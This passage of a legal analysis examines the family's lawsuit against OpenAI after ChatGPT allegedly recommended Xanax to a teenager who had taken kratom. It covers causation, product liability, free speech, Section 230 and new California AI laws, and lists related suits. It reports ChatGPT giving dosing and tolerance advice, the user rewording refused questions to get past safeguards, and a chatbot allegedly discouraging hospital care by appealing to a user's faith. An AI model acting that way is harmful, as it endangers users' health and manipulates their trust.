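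| Use the model that came before GPT-4o | OpenAI introduced the problem with GPT-4o or a later update |

If none of the first four changes made much difference, the model may have lacked information about kratom. That would suggest a problem with its training data, which isn't among the complaint's five features. SFGATE notes that ChatGPT described cough-syrup intoxication in "plateaus", a term common on Reddit. Rob Eleveld, who runs the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that advocates for AI regulation, told SFGATE that models trained on the whole internet can never be safe for health questions. His claim is too broad, since ChatGPT gave good advice at the start of the May 17 conversation, but poor sources could explain some of its mistakes.

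Reruns can show what caused an answer, but not whether OpenAI intended it. OpenAI's instructions to the people who wrote and rated training answers about drugs, from before and after May 2024, would be the most useful documents for judging intent. If OpenAI told them to prefer answers with specific doses over refusals, the family could fairly call the advice a design choice. If it told them to reject answers with specific doses and GPT-4o gave doses anyway, the failure was probably unintended. It would then matter whether test results or user reports had alerted the company before May 31, 2025.

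The full chat logs would help test the claim that Nelson worked around the safeguards. They would show how often ChatGPT gave him dosing information the first time he asked, and how often it did so only after he reworded a question it had refused.

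## Whether the advice caused the death

Even if a design flaw in GPT-4o produced the May 31 reply, the family can't recover damages for Nelson's death unless the flaw helped cause it. They need to show that he would probably have lived if ChatGPT had answered differently, either because he wouldn't have taken Xanax or because he would have gotten help. The medical evidence that Xanax contributed to his death is fairly good, but the evidence connecting his Xanax use to ChatGPT is weaker, because no published account gives the time he took it or the amount.

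### What the drugs did

According to SFGATE, the toxicology report found a fatal combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom, which probably depressed Nelson's central nervous system until he asphyxiated. The only measurement in the press accounts is his blood alcohol level, 0.125%. That is about one and a half times the usual legal limit for driving, but well below the levels, typically above 0.3%, at which alcohol alone tends to kill. If Nelson weighed 236 pounds, as PPC Land reports, a level of 0.125% means he had roughly six standard drinks still in his body when he died.

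Cells in the brainstem set the rhythm of breathing. When sensors there and in the arteries detect rising carbon dioxide, a healthy sleeper breathes harder or wakes. Opioids slow the rhythm and make the brain respond less to carbon dioxide. Alcohol and benzodiazepines deepen sedation and relax the muscles that keep the throat open. A person who has taken all three can breathe too little and fail to wake up, so amounts he has survived separately can kill him when combined. Kratom may also slow the liver enzyme that clears alprazolam (Xanax), which would leave more of the drug in the blood for longer.

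Deaths from kratom alone are rare. *Unintentional Drug Overdose Deaths with Kratom Detected* (2019), by Olsen, O'Donnell and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, covers 27,338 overdose deaths in 27 states between July 2016 and December 2017. Laboratories found kratom in 152 of them, and coroners or medical examiners named it as a cause in 91. Tests found no substance other than kratom in only seven of those 91. Benzodiazepines were a listed cause in about 22% of the 152 deaths, but fentanyl was a listed cause in about 65%, so the figures are of little use for judging the risk of kratom and Xanax without a stronger opioid.

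The data are better for prescription opioids. Dasgupta and colleagues (2016) found that North Carolina patients who received both opioid painkillers and benzodiazepines died of overdoses at ten times the rate of those who received opioids alone. Differences between the patients must explain some of that gap, and kratom is generally a weaker opioid than the drugs they took. Still, the study supports the family's medical claim that adding a benzodiazepine to an opioid-like drug is dangerous.

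Nelson may also have taken 7-OH, the stronger compound he asked about that night. That could help explain why he died after taking kratom and Xanax when he had survived the same combination two weeks earlier. The liver makes some 7-OH from ordinary kratom, so finding it in his blood would not prove he took it separately, but an unusually high level compared with mitragynine would suggest he did. Medical examiners can list the two compounds separately. The Los Angeles County Medical Examiner's *Cause and Manner of Death Determined for Emily Beutner* (2026) lists both in a suicide that also involved two prescription drugs. SFGATE's summary of Nelson's report mentions only kratom.

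Craig Smolin, the toxicologist who objected to any dose of Xanax after kratom, also told SFGATE that a chatbot can't pick up on verbal cues or body language, which might have shown a doctor that Nelson was drunk or heavily sedated. His comments are good evidence that the advice was unsafe, but SFGATE doesn't report him giving an opinion on whether it killed Nelson.

### When he took them, and how much

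The toxicology results can't show whether Nelson drank before or after he asked about Xanax at 12:21 a.m. Dupré writes that he asked "after drinking", but she gives no separate source for the order of events. Blood alcohol usually falls by about 0.015 percentage points an hour. If Nelson had finished drinking by 12:21 and died three hours later, his blood alcohol when he asked would have been around 0.17%. His question was coherent and correctly spelled, which is slight evidence against his being that drunk, though a regular drinker might write that clearly at that level.

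Nelson seems to have gone against ChatGPT's advice on alcohol whether he started drinking before or after he read it. ChatGPT told him to take Xanax only if he had not taken other depressants, which ruled it out if he had already been drinking. If he started afterwards, he had met that condition when he read it, but Android Authority reports that ChatGPT also warned against combining the mix with alcohol in the same session. The order matters more for the criticism that ChatGPT failed to ask what else he had taken, because asking could have revealed the alcohol only if he had already drunk it.

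The timing of the Xanax is just as uncertain. PPC Land reports that the complaint describes blurred vision and hiccups as Nelson's symptoms worsened, and Tech Justice Law says ChatGPT "failed to recognize the physical indicators that Sam was dying". Xanax usually takes an hour or two to reach its peak level in the blood. If Nelson was already dying while he was still typing, and the chat ended soon after 12:21, the drugs responsible were probably ones he had taken before ChatGPT recommended anything that night. That would weaken the family's claim that the recommendation killed him but strengthen their claim that ChatGPT should have told him to get help.

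The full toxicology report may narrow down how much alprazolam Nelson took. According to the drug's label, a single 0.5-milligram dose, the most ChatGPT recommended, produces a peak of about 8 nanograms per milliliter of blood. A level several times higher would suggest that he took more than 0.5 milligrams or had taken some earlier. A low level would be harder to interpret, since he could have taken a small dose that night or a larger one the day before. The estimated time of death, the time of his last message and a count of the tablets left in his room would also help.

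### The substantial-factor test

Under the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), the family would have to show that OpenAI's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the death. It must be more than a remote or trivial factor, but it need not be the main cause. The family would usually also have to show that the death would not have happened without that conduct, which lawyers call "but for" causation. CBS News reports that the family says Nelson would be alive if not for ChatGPT's flawed programming.

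The family doesn't have to rule out every other explanation for the death. The council's notes quote a court's observation that causation is "ultimately a matter of probability and common sense". If a person takes a drug after someone recommends it, jurors may infer that the recommendation was part of the reason. But a mere possibility is not enough, and if the probabilities are evenly balanced, the judge must rule for the defendant instead of sending the question to the jury. The family will almost certainly need a toxicologist to testify, because few jurors know how these drugs interact.

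OpenAI might also argue that the connection is too remote as a matter of law. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a family sued Apple after a driver using its FaceTime video-call app crashed into their car and killed their young daughter. They argued that Apple should have built the iPhone to block drivers from using FaceTime. A California appeals court upheld the dismissal, partly because the phone's design was too loosely connected to the crash. The connection is much closer in the Nelson case, because ChatGPT suggested a drug and a dose to a person who had just described what was already in his body, whereas Apple had only failed to stop a driver from using the app.

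### Would he have taken the Xanax anyway?

OpenAI's best argument may be that Nelson would have taken Xanax whatever ChatGPT told him. He had been combining drugs for months, he apparently already had Xanax, and a friend had reported a severe overdose two weeks earlier. When ChatGPT refused him in 2023, he replied that he hoped he wouldn't overdose, which doesn't suggest that the refusal had changed his mind. A refusal on May 31 might not have changed it either.

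Nelson's question that night suggests that the advice made a difference. He asked about taking a small amount of Xanax for a specific purpose and seems not to have known whether it was a good idea. He might well have accepted a clear no, especially if ChatGPT had warned him that the combination could stop his breathing. His habit is evidence for both sides, because it developed during 18 months in which ChatGPT sometimes advised him on how to take drugs. On May 17 it told him that Xanax could help with nausea from kratom and called his blurred vision normal after he had apparently taken both. Even if he took Xanax before asking about it on May 31, the May 17 conversation could have led him to take it.

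The complaint overstates the connection between ChatGPT's advice and Nelson's death. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* quotes its claim that he died following the "exact medical advice" GPT-4o had approved. But Nelson mixed the drugs with alcohol, which departed from the advice, and nobody has shown that he kept to the recommended amount. The family could drop the word "exact" without weakening its case much, since legal causation depends on whether the advice contributed to his death, not on whether he followed it exactly.

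OpenAI can also point to ChatGPT's warnings. Gizmodo's *Family Sues OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT’s Advice Led to Son’s Overdose Death* reports that ChatGPT told Nelson that mixing benzodiazepines with sedatives or opioids could be dangerous. ChatGPT also warned him about alcohol. A careful reader might have heeded these warnings. But after giving them, ChatGPT recommended the Xanax even though Nelson had just reported heavy kratom use, so he may have thought the recommendation already took the danger into account.

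The family can also argue that ChatGPT should have told him to get medical help. Nelson was at home with his mother, who had taken him to a clinic the day before, so he had someone to wake and had recently shown that he would accept help. OpenAI could respond that ChatGPT urged him to get help in its first reply on May 17, and SFGATE doesn't report that he did. But that reply came before the clinic visit, and his feelings about treatment may have changed. This argument depends less than the family's other one on when he took the Xanax, provided he asked while there was still time to save him.

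### Would he have died without it?

Alcohol and a large amount of kratom can be dangerous without Xanax. If they would have killed Nelson alone, the Xanax recommendation would normally fail the "but for" test for causing his death, although the claim that ChatGPT should have sent him for help could survive. Nelson had apparently taken kratom and Xanax together on May 17 and lived, which gives OpenAI some support for blaming the alcohol. The comparison is weak, because SFGATE doesn't report whether he was also drinking that day, and the amounts on the two days were probably different.

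Half a milligram of Xanax is a modest addition for someone with a high tolerance, so the closer Nelson kept to ChatGPT's recommended dose, the more easily OpenAI can argue that the Xanax made no difference. If he took much more, Xanax is a likelier cause of death, but OpenAI can argue that he disregarded the recommendation. The family has a reasonable answer to both arguments. The council's notes quote a ruling that even "a very minor force that does cause harm is a substantial factor", and a jury could find it foreseeable that an intoxicated teenager would take more than the suggested dose.

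His tolerance may also have been lower than he thought. On May 2, ChatGPT gave him a plan for reducing his tolerance to kratom, and on May 17 it gave him advice on reducing his tolerance to Xanax. If he had followed either, an amount he was used to would have affected him more strongly on May 31. No published account reports whether he tried, and ChatGPT described his tolerance as high that night.

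California makes an exception to the "but for" test when two causes operate at once and each would have been enough to cause the harm. A jury can then treat both as substantial factors. In *Major v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco* (2017), an appeals court extended this to cases in which different partial combinations of causes would have been enough. Suppose experts concluded that kratom would have killed Nelson with either the alcohol or the Xanax. Taking away only the Xanax or only the alcohol would not have saved him, so the family could argue that the exception applies, but they would still have to connect the Xanax to ChatGPT.

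### Nelson's own choices

OpenAI could argue that Nelson's decisions to drink and to take Xanax were a superseding cause, meaning an event that breaks the chain between OpenAI's conduct and his death. The council's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025) sets out the test for a third party's later misconduct. The defendant must prove, among other things, that the conduct was a highly unusual or extraordinary response to the situation and that the defendant had no reason to expect it.

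The instruction doesn't cover the injured person's own conduct, but the same reasoning would apply poorly to the Xanax, because taking a drug is a predictable response to a chatbot suggesting a dose. It would apply better to the alcohol, because ChatGPT had advised against combining it with Xanax. Even so, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it was extraordinary for a college student to drink on a Friday night, particularly one who had already asked about mixing alcohol with Xanax.

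Causation may be harder to prove in the suicide cases against OpenAI. California courts have traditionally treated a deliberate suicide as a superseding cause of death unless the defendant's negligence produced an uncontrollable impulse. That rule does not apply to the Nelson family's case because his death was accidental.

A jury can also hold OpenAI responsible without deciding that ChatGPT contributed more to Nelson's death than his own choices did. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a negligent defendant can't avoid responsibility just because another person or event was also a substantial factor in causing the harm.

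### Comparative fault

To reduce the damages because of Nelson's own fault, OpenAI would have to prove that he was negligent and that his negligence was a substantial factor in his death. *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026) sets out these requirements for negligence claims, and *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability* (2024) sets out similar ones for defective products. The jury then assigns each side a percentage of responsibility, and the judge reduces the damages by Nelson's share. The same reduction applies to what relatives can recover for a person's death. California sets no cutoff, so the family could recover something even if the jury found Nelson 90% responsible.

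The jury would separate the family's economic damages, such as funeral costs, from noneconomic ones, such as the loss of Nelson's companionship. If it blamed both OpenAI and someone else, such as a shop that sold him kratom, OpenAI would generally have to pay only its own percentage of the noneconomic damages, a limit California has had since 1986. But OpenAI could still owe all the economic damages left after the reduction for Nelson's own fault.

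The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the jury values the family's losses at $2 million, of which $200,000 is economic and $1.8 million is noneconomic.

| Nelson's share | OpenAI's share | Kratom seller's share | OpenAI owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | None | $1,400,000 |
| 70% | 30% | None | $600,000 |
| 50% | 35% | 15% | $730,000 |

In the last row, Nelson's 50% share cuts the economic damages to $100,000, and OpenAI owes all of that. It also owes 35% of the noneconomic damages, or $630,000. The family could collect the seller's 15% share of those damages, or $270,000, only from the seller. If the family had not sued the seller, or the seller had no money, they would probably never receive it.

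## Whether the law treats a chatbot's answer as a product, speech or medical practice

Before a jury could divide responsibility between OpenAI and Nelson, OpenAI could ask the judge to throw out some or all of the family's claims by arguing that ChatGPT is not a product, that federal law protects its answers, or that software cannot practice medicine. No judge appears to have decided any of these points in an injury suit against OpenAI. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026), published on December 1, says the families are still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. The closest ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a May 2025 decision by a federal judge in Florida about another company's chatbot.

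### Whether ChatGPT is a product

Courts developed strict liability for physical goods, and most have refused to extend it to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate wild mushrooms they had picked using a reference book, and both needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled for the publisher. It reasoned that a book's paper and binding are a product but the ideas in it are not, and that strict liability would make authors and publishers afraid to share ideas.

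OpenAI could compare Nelson to the mushroom pickers, since he too relied on written information about something he was going to swallow. But the *Winter* court accepted that aeronautical charts can be products, because pilots use them as technical tools, much like a compass. It also suggested that software might be a product if it fails to do what its makers designed it to do. The family could argue that ChatGPT is closer to the chart than to the book, because it generates a new answer from each user's question and stored notes instead of giving every reader the same text.

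OpenAI's court filings describe ChatGPT as a software-based service, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). California courts don't normally apply strict liability to services, but the label a company chooses doesn't bind them. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a state appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a laptop battery that another company sold through its site. The court relied on the purposes of strict liability, such as pressing companies to improve safety and spreading the cost of injuries. Those purposes fit OpenAI well, because only OpenAI can change the model and the company has hundreds of millions of users. The comparison is imperfect because nobody doubted that the battery was a product.

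In *Garcia*, a mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company argued that strict liability did not apply because its chatbot was software, not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Judge Anne Conway let the design defect claim go ahead. Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) places her ruling in a line of cases, beginning with suits over social media addiction, in which judges consider how software functions rather than whether it is tangible.

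Conway treated the app as a product only so far as the mother's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of an age check, which a company can add without changing what its chatbot writes.

The Nelson family will find that line harder to draw, because a sentence recommending a dose of Xanax is what allegedly harmed Nelson. They could argue that the design was defective because OpenAI could have built ChatGPT to ask what else a user has taken before it discusses doses, or to withhold a dose once the user reports taking a depressant. OpenAI would reply that this is just another way of objecting to the answer. *Garcia* gives the family some help here too, since Conway observed that the boy's harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

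Her ruling does not bind a California judge. She made it before either side had proved anything, and a settlement then ended the case without an appeal. The Los Angeles County Superior Court reached a different result in the *Social Media Cases* (2023). Ruling on a demurrer in a group of coordinated lawsuits, Judge Carolyn Kuhl held that product liability law did not fit social media platforms, but she allowed a negligence claim to continue. The San Francisco judge is free to disagree with that decision because it also came from a trial court. Unlike a social network, OpenAI's chatbot writes the harmful material itself, and that difference favors the Nelson family.

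The main 2026 ruling in a death case against OpenAI leaves the question open. On April 13, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in San Francisco refused to pause or dismiss *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, a suit over a murder-suicide. He found "doubt" that a related state case would resolve the federal one, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Both cases include strict liability claims, Daily Journal (2026) reports, so a federal judge and a state judge could disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product.

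The first answer in state court will probably come from the coordinated ChatGPT cases. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of Tech Justice Law's suits against OpenAI are part of that proceeding. If the judge rules on product status, the ruling will affect many families besides the Nelsons.

The family can keep its two strict liability claims only if the court holds that ChatGPT is a product and that a defect in it can cause a dangerous answer. Otherwise, the family loses those claims and the risk-benefit test. The family may also have to rewrite its negligence claims over design and warnings so that they no longer depend on ChatGPT being a product. The unfair competition claim could continue, as could the claim against Altman to the extent that it rests on negligence. The wrongful death claim and survival action can continue if at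 least one other claim survives to support them.

OpenAI could also cite *Winter* against a negligence claim, because that court found the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. The argument is weaker for OpenAI because the publisher had printed someone else's research, while OpenAI trained and could test the system that wrote the answer. California law also generally holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, so OpenAI would need to persuade the court to make an exception.

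### The First Amendment

A court could accept that ChatGPT is a product and still find that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's answers. The amendment limits damages awards as well as censorship, because the threat of a large verdict can keep people from speaking. Character.AI relied on this limit in *Garcia*, where its motion compared the case to "dismissed suits about music, movies, television, and video games" (quoted in slides from George Mason University, 2026).

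One such suit reached a California appeals court in *McCollum v. CBS* (1988). The parents of a 19-year-old who shot himself while listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music had sued the singer and his record company. The court threw out the case, holding that the songs were protected speech because they were neither intended nor likely to cause an immediate suicide. Under that test, the Nelson family would almost certainly lose, since nobody alleges that OpenAI wanted Nelson to die.

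OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's answers deserve the same protection because its staff express their own judgment when they decide how the model should discuss a subject such as drugs. It could also argue that users have a right to receive information, whether or not a machine can speak. The second argument has already had some success, because Conway accepted that Character.AI could assert its users' right to receive speech.

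The free-speech defense is especially useful against the family's request for an injunction. A court order requiring ChatGPT to refuse all questions about illicit drugs would block accurate safety information as well as bad advice for users who had done nothing wrong. Judges are much more suspicious of orders that restrict speech by topic than of damages for one harmful statement.

Conway was skeptical that a chatbot's output is speech. According to Futurism, she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media laws. Barrett questioned whether a company expresses anything when it leaves decisions about content to an AI system.

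Conway ruled that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech, Cheddar reports, and the law firm Winston & Strawn notes that she limited this to that stage of the case. She could have changed her mind after hearing evidence about how people at Character.AI shaped the chatbot's replies. The family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law Project therefore overstate the ruling when they read it as a finding that chatbot outputs "are not protected speech" because they lack human intention.

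That kind of evidence creates a problem for the Nelson family, who cite the Model Spec's guidance on drugs to show that OpenAI chose a dangerous design. The better they prove that people at OpenAI decided how ChatGPT would talk about drugs, the more its answers look like the result of the human judgment that Conway found missing.

But the family doesn't need to win this argument, because courts often hold people liable for harmful words, such as a doctor's bad advice or a company's misleading instructions. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another driver off the road and killed him. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station, writing that the First Amendment does not excuse physical injury "merely because achieved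 by word, rather than act".

ChatGPT's last known advice to Nelson looks more like the radio contest than like a song, because it suggested an immediate action to someone who had asked whether Xanax would ease his nausea. It was also a private reply about his own symptoms. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), a Supreme Court case about an investment newsletter, Justice Byron White made a similar distinction in a separate opinion. He thought the government could license people who advise a client on that client's circumstances, but not people who publish general advice. OpenAI could respond that the Xanax dose was an ordinary starting dose found in any drug reference. But a drug reference would not have offered that dose as the answer to Nelson's nausea after he had reported taking kratom, as ChatGPT did.

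A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case after ChatGPT invented an accusation against a radio host. The journalist who received the answer did not believe it, and the judge found neither fault by OpenAI nor any damages. *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (Thyagarajan, 2025) reports that the court found the company could not be held liable for erroneous text, which could suggest broader protection than the ruling gives. The judge also relied on ChatGPT's warnings about errors. That reasoning could help OpenAI in the Nelson case, but someone who acts on a false answer is in a very different position from someone who checks it and finds that it is wrong.

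To win, the family would need a court to hold either that the answers are not protected speech or that the First Amendment allows damages for negligent advice of this kind. The second holding is safer for a judge because it would not require deciding whether a chatbot's output is speech. If OpenAI won on both points, it could defeat the negligence and strict liability claims, at least where they depend on what ChatGPT wrote. The family could still pursue false advertising under the Unfair Competition Law, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims, but they could not recover damages for Nelson's death under that law.

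### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Because of it, people generally can't sue a social network over another user's post. OpenAI raised it as a defense in the Raine case.

To claim Section 230 protection for ChatGPT's answer to Nelson, OpenAI would have to attribute the answer to somebody else. It could argue that the model learned about kratom and Xanax from text other people wrote, and that Nelson's own question prompted the reply. That argument would be reasonable if ChatGPT had quoted a forum post or summarized a web page he had asked about.

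The published part of the May 31 exchange shows nothing like that. ChatGPT composed a new answer, and under Section 230 a company counts as a provider of content if it is even partly responsible for creating it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Daily Journal that Section 230 does not apply "because OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT output". Justice Neil Gorsuch similarly suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that the law would not protect text an AI system generates, but a justice's remarks at a hearing are not binding.

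Lawyers who defend companies also see limits to the Section 230 defense. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) distinguishes claims over third parties' content, which Section 230 bars, from claims over a platform's own design or warnings. California judges have drawn the same distinction for social media. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that a state judge again rejected the defense in November 2025 and sent three cases to trial. Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026) reports that a San Jose judge tentatively rejected it in February 2026 in the state's suit against TikTok. OpenAI's defense is weaker than those companies' because social networks mostly carry other people's posts, while ChatGPT generates its own answers.

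OpenAI's two federal defenses are also hard to reconcile. Under the First Amendment, it would argue that ChatGPT's answers express OpenAI's choices, and under Section 230, that they are other people's information. Defendants may argue defenses that contradict each other, but judges notice when they do. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia reasoned that if TikTok's video recommendations are its own speech, Section 230 can't protect them. OpenAI could avoid most of this conflict by basing its First Amendment defense only on users' right to receive information.

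The family needs the court to hold that OpenAI at least partly created the answer, which is probably the easiest of the rulings it needs. If it lost on this point, its claims over the Xanax recommendation would fail under both strict liability and negligence. A claim that OpenAI failed to warn people about ChatGPT's weaknesses would have a better chance, because that warning would come from OpenAI.

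### Whether ChatGPT practiced medicine

California's *Business and Professions Code section 2052* makes it a crime for a person without a medical license to treat the sick, or to diagnose or prescribe for any "physical or mental condition". Punishment can include a fine of up to $10,000 and imprisonment. The section also bans unlicensed people from advertising or presenting themselves as practicing medicine.

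No published excerpt shows ChatGPT telling Nelson that it was a doctor, so the family has to rely on what the chatbot did. This makes their case harder than Pennsylvania's case over a chatbot character called Emilie, which allegedly said it was a doctor and had gone to medical school, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Pennsylvania also bans posing as a doctor, so the state may not need to show that the character treated anybody.

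OpenAI's answer to the medical claim will probably resemble its answer to an insurer, Nippon Life, which accused ChatGPT of practicing law without a license. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practice law, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). JetStream Security, a technology vendor, reports that OpenAI also argues in its motion that ChatGPT is not a person.

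Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code Section 2030-2041* (2010), a "person" in the medical practice law can be a corporation. The family can therefore concede that ChatGPT is only software and still argue that OpenAI practiced medicine through it.

There is some precedent for applying the ban to someone who never sees patients. ILRC's *B&P C 2052*, a guide for immigration lawyers, describes a 2010 appeal in which the court upheld the conviction of a medical marijuana practice's owner who had not treated patients himself. California courts generally can't rely on that decision because it is unpublished. More recently, the California Attorney General sued an engineer who co-founded the clinic chain Carbon Health, alleging that he and his companies let unlicensed people direct medical care. In both cases people were providing the care, so a court would have to go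 further to apply the ban to an answer generated by software.

A court would also have to decide whether ChatGPT prescribed anything or treated Nelson. OpenAI could argue that prescribing a drug means authorizing a pharmacist to supply it, which ChatGPT can't do. The family's better argument is that ChatGPT recommended a drug and a dose for a symptom, which is a large part of how a doctor treats someone. But if that counted as treatment, a person who told a nauseous friend to take an antacid might be committing a crime. A judge would want a narrower rule, perhaps one that covered only businesses giving individual advice about prescription drugs.

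The theory is also in tension with the family's strict liability claims. California treats medical care as a service and does not hold doctors strictly liable for it, so the more ChatGPT's reply resembles a consultation, the less it resembles a product. The family can plead both theories and let the judge choose between them.

Winning on the unlicensed-practice issue would let the family ask the court to presume that OpenAI was negligent. Losing would end their separate negligence claim for unlicensed practice and remove one basis for their unfair competition claim. In an earlier suit over their son's suicide, Zane Shamblin's parents also use unfair competition law to accuse OpenAI of practicing psychotherapy without a license, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

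The ordinary negligence claims would survive, because a company can give careless drug advice without practicing medicine. *Designed to Cross*, a Stanford Law School commentary on the Nippon Life case, takes a similar view of legal advice, arguing that the unlicensed practice claim "tests the wrong question" and that other claims may survive without it. The same is probably true for the Nelson family, because their basic complaint is that the advice was dangerous, and it would have been just as dangerous from a licensed doctor.

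### The two laws that took effect in 2026

The family also cites two newer California laws, both in force since January 1, 2026.

| Law | What it does | Who can use it | In force when Nelson died? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and Professions Code 2052 | Bans practicing medicine without a license | Prosecutors directly, private plaintiffs indirectly | Yes |
| Business and Professions Code 4999.9 | Bans AI from implying that a licensed human is giving health advice | Licensing boards | No |
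| Civil Code 1714.46 | Bars the defense that AI caused the harm autonomously | Plaintiffs in a civil case | No |

PPC Land numbers the last one 1741.46, apparently by mistake, since the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46.

Section 4999.9 of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) lets regulators enforce existing bans on false professional titles against companies that develop or deploy AI. It also prohibits any term, letter or phrase in an AI system's advertising or functions implying that a "natural person" with a health care license is providing the advice. A chatbot that called itself "Dr. Emilie" could easily violate this section.

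PPC Land reports the family's argument that ChatGPT's dosage advice and its assessments of Nelson's tolerance were what the law aimed to prevent. The law's text doesn't support that argument well. It restricts how an AI system presents its advice but doesn't prohibit the system from giving any, and a dose in milligrams does not imply that a licensed human wrote it. The family would need to find messages in which ChatGPT claimed or suggested such a license.

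The family probably can't sue directly under section 4999.9 either. California courts allow private suits under a statute only if the Legislature showed it intended them, a rule the state's Supreme Court applied in *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010). Section 4999.9 lets the licensing boards enforce it, including by seeking injunctions, and does not mention private plaintiffs. Bloomberg Law describes the complaint as bringing a claim under this law, but PPC Land's list of the nine claims doesn't include it as a separate claim, so the family may be using the law to support the others.

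Plaintiffs can use the Unfair Competition Law to challenge a practice that violates another statute, even one they could not sue under directly. They can also cite a statute to show what reasonable care required. Neither approach supports a claim over Nelson's death unless section 4999.9 applied in May 2025.

California courts presume that a new statute applies only to later events unless the Legislature clearly provides otherwise. In *Evangelatos v. Superior Court* (1988), the state's Supreme Court relied on this presumption when it refused to apply a 1986 rule, under which each defendant pays only its own share of noneconomic damages, to injuries that predated the rule. Neither of the 2025 acts expressly applies to earlier events.

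There is an exception for a statute that only clarifies what the law already was. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) gives the family some support, because it says the bill "clarifies" that existing bans on false titles apply to AI. But the California Assembly's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) says the bill "extends" their enforceability, and an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says the law at the time explicitly covered only individuals and corporations. The summary printed with the final act also refers to "expanding the scope of existing crimes". The last three documents make it hard to argue that the act changed nothing.

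The family has a better chance of persuading the court to apply section 1714.46, because it governs what a defendant may argue in court, and new trial rules usually apply to trials that start after they take effect. OpenAI could respond that taking away a defense changes the legal consequences of what it did in 2025. In *Tapia v. Superior Court* (1991), a criminal case, the California Supreme Court used this distinction between trial rules and changes to legal consequences to decide which parts of a new law could apply to an earlier crime.

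The dispute may not matter much in practice. According to Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office, the law covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI (*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025), so it would clearly cover OpenAI. But it still allows the company's more useful arguments. Defendants can present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. OpenAI could not argue that ChatGPT acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the answer, and a jury might find the two arguments hard to tell apart.

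The dates matter less for the injunction, which would govern what ChatGPT does in the future. To get it, the family could rely on section 4999.9 without asking the judge to apply it retroactively, but they would still need evidence that the current ChatGPT presents its advice as coming from a licensed human.

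## Other suits over ChatGPT's medical advice and what followed

Since the Nelson family sued in May 2026, at least three more suits have accused OpenAI of giving medical advice without a license. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued in July. By the end of October, David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old man from Washington, and the parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy, had also sued. All three cases concern treatment for an illness, so OpenAI can't defend itself by saying the user wanted to get high. The table also includes the earlier suit over the suicide of Adam Raine.

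| Person | What ChatGPT allegedly did | Outcome | Date of suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine, 16 | Discussed suicide with him and helped him plan it | Died by suicide | August 26, 2025 |
| Sam Nelson, 19 | Recommended Xanax after he had taken kratom | Died of an accidental overdose | May 12, 2026 |
| Scott Winters | Discouraged him from going to the hospital | Survived blood clots in both lungs | July 22, 2026 |
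| David Rosenthal, 39 | Helped him choose medications and doses | Went to the hospital with mental health problems | By October 16, 2026 |
| Bowen Wan, 31 | Designed a schedule for coming off her epilepsy drug | Died | October 27, 2026 |

### Scott Winters

Winters had a bilateral pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block arteries in both lungs. He says in Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* that he had serious symptoms for six weeks while ChatGPT attributed them to something else. The complaint alleges that GPT-4o told him hospital care was unnecessary or even harmful, and that it appealed to his faith to win his trust. Winters says he lost his job, his ministry and his home.

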